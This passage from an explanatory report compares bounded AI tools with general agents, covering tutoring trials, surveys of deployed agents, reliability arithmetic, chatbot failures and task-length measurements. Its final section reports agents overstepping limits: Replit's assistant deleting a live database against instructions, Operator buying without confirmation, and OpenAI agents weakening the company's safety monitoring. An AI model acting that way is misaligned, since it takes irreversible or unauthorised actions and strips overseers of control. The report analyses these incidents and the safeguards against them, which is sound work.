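They also spent about the same time learning with or without AI, whereas a student doing homework can stop as soon as it is finished. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) analysed records from the mathematics platform ALEKS and found that generative AI reduced both the time students spent on problems and how much they learned from them. Most of its authors work for McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS. Contractor and Reyes also cite a study by Strömberg and colleagues of secondary students in China, in which AI lowered exam scores mainly among those who finished their homework fastest. Students who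 used AI but took as long as those without it did just as well on the exams.

Other experiments mostly favour using AI as a tutor. Contractor and Reyes identified six that gave learners the same tool and randomly steered some towards using it as a tutor. Later test scores rose in four of them, including the Turkish study, by 0.13 to 0.22 standard deviations in three and by 0.78 in the fourth. A gain of 0.2 would move an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 58th. In one of the two exceptions, students learned no more from a more structured tutor than from ChatGPT.

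### Study modes in general chatbots

General chatbots now include restricted tutors, such as ChatGPT's study mode and Gemini's Guided Learning, which coaches students through problems. According to *AI at School*, turning an existing model into a tutor usually means adding a long hidden prompt with instructions not to give the answer straight away. A school can therefore get a bounded tutor inside a general product without buying a separate one.

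*Teaching with Gemini* (LearnLM Team and Fab AI, 2026) reports a trial of Guided Learning with 1,763 junior secondary students in 48 mathematics classes in Sierra Leone. For eight weeks, teachers in the AI group were asked to use Guided Learning in half of their lessons. Their students gained 0.26 standard deviations more than students in the other classes, a difference unlikely to arise by chance alone (*p* = 0.029). Google's *Empowering African students and teachers with AI* equates this with 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress in low- and middle-income countries. That conversion is based on a typical yearly gain of only about 0.15 to 0.22 standard deviations.

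The trial's entry in the AEA RCT Registry lists 24 classes with Guided Learning and 24 without it. No group used ordinary Gemini chat, so the trial can't show whether Guided Learning taught students more than open chat would have.

A study mode also works only while the student leaves it on. In the Turkish school, students could open only the assigned chat on their laptops, and a teacher and another staff member watched to enforce this. A student at home who is tired of hints can switch to an ordinary chat in seconds. Many might want to, since *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses* (2026) cites a survey in which 46% of college students in science and technology subjects used AI as a shortcut to answers.

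### Tools designed by university instructors

Hamsa Bastani, who co-led the Turkish study, said in *AI at School* that she had yet to find an "actually good" AI chatbot built for learning. She has since co-written *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026), which reports better results from a much larger trial. The trial followed 7,200 students over three semesters, from spring 2025 to spring 2026. Instructors in subjects such as statistics and data analysis designed AI tools for their own courses. The researchers randomly chose which classes would start using the tools immediately and which would wait a term, then compared how much each group's exam scores had changed from earlier years.

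Scores on supervised exams taken without AI rose by 0.32 standard deviations more in the classes that used the tools (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.59). Students in the other classes could presumably still use ordinary chatbots on their own, so the result probably reflects the effect of adding well-designed tools more than the effect of AI compared with no AI. The trial measured learning over whole terms, much longer than the Turkish sessions. But few classes used the tools for a second or third term, so it is unclear whether the gains would continue when instructors repeat a course.

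The average class used its tools for three purposes, such as practice questions, coaching and role-play with simulated business contacts. Most instructors required students to attempt a problem and explain their reasoning before they received an answer. This rule was sometimes hard to enforce with a prompt. One instructor rewrote the prompt several times, but the AI kept answering the discussion questions. The trial was too small to show which designs worked best.

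A better model may not make much difference. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, which combined results from many studies, found no significant difference between model versions, though it compared only older ones such as ChatGPT-3.5 and ChatGPT-4.

Choosing suitable problems may help more. The Hechinger Report describes a trial in which every student had the same AI tutor, which did not give away answers. Half worked through a fixed sequence of problems, while the software adjusted the difficulty for the other half to suit their progress. The second group did better on the final exam. The Turkish tutor helped students with a fixed set of problems, which may be one reason it prevented harm without raising exam scores.

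## Agents and assistants that organisations put to work

Unlike the tutoring tools, which could only write messages, an agent can issue a refund, edit a database or send an email before anyone has looked at its work. An organisation that uses one therefore also has to decide what the agent may do. Most of the systems in this section use a general-purpose model to do a fairly well-defined job. They differ mainly in how much authority people give them.

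### Fixed workflows and agents that choose their own steps

The usual distinction between workflows and agents comes from *Building effective agents*, a 2024 guide by Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang of Anthropic. In a workflow, developers set the order of the steps in advance and call language models at particular points. In an agent, the model directs its own process and decides which tools to use. The programmer Simon Willison, in a note of the same title, praises Schluntz and Zhang for defining their terms, because most people who talk about agents assume that everyone shares their definition.

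An office could handle supplier invoices with a workflow or an agent. In a workflow, a model would read each invoice and extract the supplier, the amount and the order number. Ordinary code would compare these with the purchase order and send any mismatch to a clerk. With an agent, the office would give it access to the email, ordering and payment systems and tell it to process the invoice. If the order number were missing, the workflow would stop, but the agent might search old emails for it. A later guide, Anthropic's *Building Effective AI Agents*, lists this ability to adapt and recover from errors among the main strengths of agents.

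That freedom also makes an agent harder to test. Developers can try all three paths through a workflow with three branches. An agent that chooses among five tools at each of ten steps could follow any of 5¹⁰ paths, or nearly ten million. Most of them would never occur, but nobody can predict which ones will.

### What companies had deployed by late 2025

Companies often use the word "agent" for both task-bounded tools and general-purpose chatbots. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed the teams behind 20 agents and surveyed 306 people who build agents. They based their main results on the interviews and 86 survey responses about systems in use or in a pilot. Some of those systems had more than a million users a day.

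| Feature of the deployed systems | Share | Number of answers |
|---|---|---|
| At most 10 steps before a person steps in | 68% | 60 |
| Fewer than 5 steps before a person steps in | 47% | 60 |
| People check the outputs | 74% | 31 |
| Another language model checks the outputs | 52% | 31 |
| Fixed rules check the outputs | 42% | 31 |
| The main users are people, not other software | 92.5% | 67 |
| A response may take minutes or longer | 66% | 53 |

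Sixteen of the 20 teams interviewed had built structured workflows. One system prepares requests for insurance approval of medical treatment. It always looks up the patient's coverage, checks whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks. The model decides how to complete each step but can't change the order or the goal. Only one team let its agent explore freely, and that agent worked in an isolated copy of the company's systems, where automated tests checked its changes before they went live.

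Most of these systems were built on general-purpose models. Seventeen of the 20 teams used closed models from companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, and 14 used their models without further training. Teams avoided further training partly because they would have had to repeat it whenever the supplier released a new version.

Builders chose simple designs mainly because they had trouble making agents reliable. Core technical performance, which includes reliability, was the top development priority for 38%, compared with 17% for compliance and 3% for governance. They often had no quick way to tell whether an agent had done its job. A team can test a programming agent's code within minutes, but the team behind an insurance agent may learn of a mistake only when an approval is delayed or the company loses money. Three quarters of the teams had no set of test cases with known answers, and relied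 on user feedback and on comparing versions in live use.

Teams also limited the damage an agent could do. One agent investigates faults in a company's computer systems but can only read data, so it writes a report and an engineer makes the repair. Another has the same access rights as the employee using it. Teams that used a language model to check outputs always added human review. Two of them had the checking model rate its confidence in each answer, then sent experts the low-confidence answers and a random sample of the rest.

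Despite these limits, 83% of the builders who had compared their agent with other software or with people doing the job preferred the agent. Speed mattered less than one might expect, because an agent that takes several minutes can still be ten times faster than the person who used to do the work.

The survey is a poor guide to how common any of this is. Pan and colleagues recruited people through their own professional networks, online communities and events for agent developers. Most of the interviewed teams were in the Americas, and companies with failed projects had little reason to take part. Respondents could skip any question, and the 74% figure for human checking is based on only 31 answers. The true share could be between about 59% and 89% from chance alone. The researchers relied on what builders told them and did not inspect the systems.

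The answers also date from 2025, and newer models can work for much longer without help. Pan and colleagues expect builders to keep humans involved as a deliberate design choice, but builders may have since raised the number of steps they allow.

### How errors add up over many steps

Limiting the number of steps makes sense because each extra step is another chance to fail. If each step succeeds independently with probability *p*, and any failed step causes the whole task to fail, an agent completes a task of *n* steps with probability *p*ⁿ. At 99% per step, it completes a 10-step task about 90% of the time and a 50-step task about 61% of the time. To complete 90% of 50-step tasks, it would need to get 99.8% of its steps right.

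The formula assumes errors are independent, but in practice they often cluster in certain tasks. Suppose 90% of an office's tasks are routine and the agent never makes an error on them, while on the other 10% each step succeeds only 90% of the time. The average success rate per step is still 99%. But the agent completes all the routine 50-step tasks and almost none of the difficult ones, so it succeeds about 90% of the time overall, rather than the 61% given by the formula.

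Real agents show some of this clustering. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, ran OpenAI's GPT-5 several times on software tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Another kind of dependence makes errors more harmful. An agent that opens the wrong customer's file at step 2 may carry out the remaining 48 steps perfectly on the wrong account. The formula already counts that task as a failure, so these steps don't lower the success rate, but each one adds to the damage.

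Checks and retries can recover much of the lost reliability. If a check catches a share *c* of the errors, and a second attempt succeeds with probability *r*, the chance that a step ends well rises to:

*p* + (1 − *p*) × *c* × *r*

If *p* is 99%, a check catches 80% of errors, and a second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first, each step succeeds 99.8% of the time and a 50-step task succeeds about 90% of the time. But an agent that misunderstood an instruction once may misunderstand it again. If the second attempt works only half the time, the success rate for 50 steps falls to about 74%.

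A person can also do the checking. If someone reviews the work after every ten steps, catches every error and sends the agent back to the last approved point, all 50-step tasks eventually succeed. They take about 55 steps on average, because about one in ten of the ten-step blocks needs repeating. Each task needs at least five reviews, and the experiments with radiologists suggest that reviewers will miss some errors.

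Repeating a whole task helps only if something can recognise a good result. An agent that succeeds on 80% of independent attempts has a 99.97% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts, but only a 33% chance of succeeding all five times. The higher figure matters to a programmer with good automated tests, because the tests pick out the version that works. An agent handling a customer's refund request gets only one attempt. Retrying also cannot undo a payment or an email that has already been sent, so those steps have to be checked beforehand.

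### What the reliability measures add

The models that Rabanser and colleagues tested became much more accurate between 2024 and 2026 but only slightly more reliable. The detailed results help show which limits on an agent are useful.

Researchers made the agents' tools fail with a probability of 20%, for example by returning an error message. Most models coped well. The researchers also recorded what each agent did when it repeated a task. Agents tended to use the same kinds of action each time but in a different order, and the amount of computing they used varied widely, especially on open-ended tasks. An auditor who has approved one run therefore can't assume that the next will follow the same path or use the same amount of computing. A fixed workflow avoids most of this variation because developers have set the order of its steps.

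Newer models had become better at telling their successes from their failures in simulated customer service. They had not improved at this in open-ended research and file handling, and some of the newest were worse. If a company's agent is designed to request help when its confidence is low, the company could therefore rely on it more for airline bookings than for general office work.

Rabanser and colleagues also checked whether the customer-service agents followed four rules: verify the customer's identity, make no unauthorised changes, charge or refund the correct amount, and don't let customers talk them out of the policy. The newest models broke the rules least. Wrong amounts were the most common violation across all models. A bounded product could largely prevent these by calculating refunds in ordinary code and using the model only to collect the details.

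To score safety, they gave each violation a severity of 0.25, 0.5 or 1, and computed:

1 − (share of tasks with a violation) × (average severity of those violations)

An agent that breaks a minor rule in 10% of tasks gets a safety score of 1 − 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.975. An agent that commits a severe violation in 2.5% of tasks gets the same score, though few companies would think the two equally safe. Rabanser and colleagues keep this score out of their overall reliability average because an average can hide rare disasters, but the score is itself an average and can hide them too. A buyer would learn more from the number of severe violations. A language model judged the violations, which adds some error.

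They recommend that organisations set minimum scores for consistency and safety that an agent must reach before it leaves a pilot. These minimums are easiest to set when the agent has a defined job.

### Two chatbots that kept to their subject

Limiting a system to a defined subject does not by itself make it reliable. Two well-known failures involved chatbots that answered questions about one organisation's rules and could not take actions.

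New York City launched its MyCity chatbot in October 2023 to help people start and run businesses. The city promised trusted information from more than 2,000 of its web pages. In March 2024, Colin Lecher reported in The Markup that the chatbot was telling businesses to break the law. It told landlords they could turn away tenants who pay with housing vouchers, which is illegal in the city with few exceptions. It also told employers they could take a share of workers' tips and told shops they could refuse cash, although the city had banned cashless shops in 2020.

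Mayor Eric Adams acknowledged the errors but kept the chatbot online as a pilot, and the city strengthened its warnings to users. In January 2026 his successor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and said the city would shut it down to save money, according to The Markup.

Air Canada's chatbot had the even narrower job of helping the airline's customers. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt asked it about bereavement fares after his grandmother died. It told him he could buy a ticket at the normal price and claim the discount within 90 days. He did so, but the airline refused to pay because its policy did not allow claims after travel. The chatbot's answer had linked to the page that stated this policy.

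Moffatt took Air Canada to a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia, where the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its chatbot. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the tribunal ruled that the company is responsible for everything on its website, whether it comes from a page or a chatbot. It saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the site against another, and ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. Ars Technica reported that month that the chatbot seemed to have disappeared from the site.

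The airline did not tell the tribunal how its chatbot worked, and Moffatt used it weeks before ChatGPT came out. The error may have been a hallucination, or someone may have written the wrong rule into a prepared answer. If the answer was prepared, the lesson would be about keeping two copies of a policy consistent, which has little to do with language models.

In both cases the organisation had limited the subject, but people could still ask about tips or refunds in countless ways, as lawyers can with a legal research tool. Users would have struggled to notice a mistake because they were asking about rules they didn't know. No employee saw an answer before the customer relied on it.

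Tighter limits on the product could have helped. The airline could have answered refund questions by showing the text of its policy instead of a summary, or by asking for the travel date on a form and applying the rule in code. Customers would have found this less convenient, but the airline could have tested every possible answer.

### How long a task agents can finish

Critics of bounded tools can point to how quickly agents have improved. METR measures this by the length of the tasks an agent can complete, based on how long a human expert would need. It gives each agent a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the task's length. The 50% time horizon is the length at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success, and the 80% horizon, which is always shorter, is the length at which it gives an 80% chance.

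METR put GPT-5's 50% horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, but its 80% horizon at only about 25 minutes. A 99% horizon would be closer to what many organisations want, but METR doesn't publish one because measuring it would take many more very short tasks. Extending the curve behind these estimates to 99% would give about half a minute for GPT-5, though there are too few data to take that number literally.

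In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (March 2026) reported a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which is newer than GPT-5. A model released two and a half months before Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about five hours. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks that long.

METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published the new results in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

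Some doublings are harder to achieve than others. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for those systems than tasks that take people two minutes. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

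METR's results are also weak evidence of how well models do work that a computer can't mark. Its standard tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the November update included some tasks that depend on judgement. Models designed new tests for AI systems, but METR's staff considered none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

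### Results from real work

Companies have begun to publish how well agents handle requests from their own staff. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed on 75% of complex programming tasks for the software that runs finished models. Even within one company, an agent's success depends heavily on the kind of task, so a manager could not use an overall average to decide which jobs to hand over.

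The 80% horizon is much shorter on this kind of work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) used the leading models' scores on a general index of AI capability to estimate their 80% horizon at 26.7 hours. That is 133 times the figure in OpenAI's internal data and 177 times the figure in Google's, which are therefore about 12 minutes and 9 minutes. When Naam compared estimates for the same models the companies had used, the estimates were still 33 and 41 times the internal figures.

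Part of the gap may come from requests that nobody could have fulfilled. If 15% of staff requests were impossible or too vague, an agent would need to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall (0.80/0.85). Benchmark designers remove such tasks, but employees often make such requests. The low figures are therefore a fair warning to a manager who plans to let an agent handle every incoming request unsupervised, but they probably understate what the agent could do with well-chosen tasks.

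Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, got a similar result. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models, including the two that lead Epoch AI's capabilities index, on real tasks from the organisation's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

### The case for general agents

Agents now do work that no fixed workflow could. By late 2026 they often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes agents that carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Developers can't write out the steps of such a task in advance, because each result determines what to try next. Stopping the agent for review every ten steps would remove most of its value.

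People at OpenAI still set the research priorities and judge which results to pursue. The agent therefore has a lot of freedom within a task but little influence over which tasks it does. This arrangement is fairly close to what Drexler proposed, so Branwen's prediction that agents would displace tools is only partly right.

Fixed workflows also need upkeep, because developers have to add a branch for each situation they didn't foresee. Those situations may outnumber the ones they did foresee. At Penda Health, for example, decision trees failed to cover most of the cases in its clinics. An agent can often handle an unfamiliar invoice format or a renamed database column without anyone rewriting the program.

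Upgrading the model can also cause trouble. Pan and colleagues found that teams had fitted their instructions and tests so closely to one model that a newer, more capable one could break the system. Some teams therefore kept old models running alongside new ones. An agent built on detailed instructions has the same problem, which counts against elaborate designs of either kind. A short workflow with one model call may be the easiest to maintain.

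Agents can also be expensive to run. Udinmwen reports that some AI researchers spend up to $23,000 a day on coding agents. That may be worthwhile for a company whose researchers are scarce and highly paid, but an office that processes thousands of similar invoices would probably save money with a workflow.

### When an agent goes beyond its instructions

An agent that can work around obstacles on its own may also bypass rules. Rabanser and colleagues cite two incidents from 2025. An assistant from the software company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions not to, and OpenAI's Operator made a purchase without getting the required confirmation from the user. The problem has persisted in more capable models. According to ABC News, OpenAI reported two cases in October 2026 in which its agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring.

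Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, which THE Journal described in September 2026, ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Under the draft, a model must accept being shut down and must fail a task rather than work around the rules. At the time, Microsoft was not yet using the draft to train models, but it planned to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

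The rule would make agents somewhat less useful. An agent that isn't permitted to search old emails might have to stop and ask a clerk for a missing order number, as the workflow would. For an invoice, the delay matters little compared with a wrong payment. In a long research task, frequent stops could cancel out most of the time saved, so the organisation would have to give the agent broader permissions from the start.

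The rule also works only if the model recognises that it applies. OpenAI's agents treated ordinary instructions as permission, and a model trained to obey Microsoft's code could make the same mistake. An agent whose account has no access to the monitoring settings can't change them through that account, however it interprets its instructions. Several of the teams Pan and colleagues interviewed had already chosen this kind of limit. Someone has to decide in advance which systems the job needs, which is easier for processing invoices than for a request to "look into" a problem.
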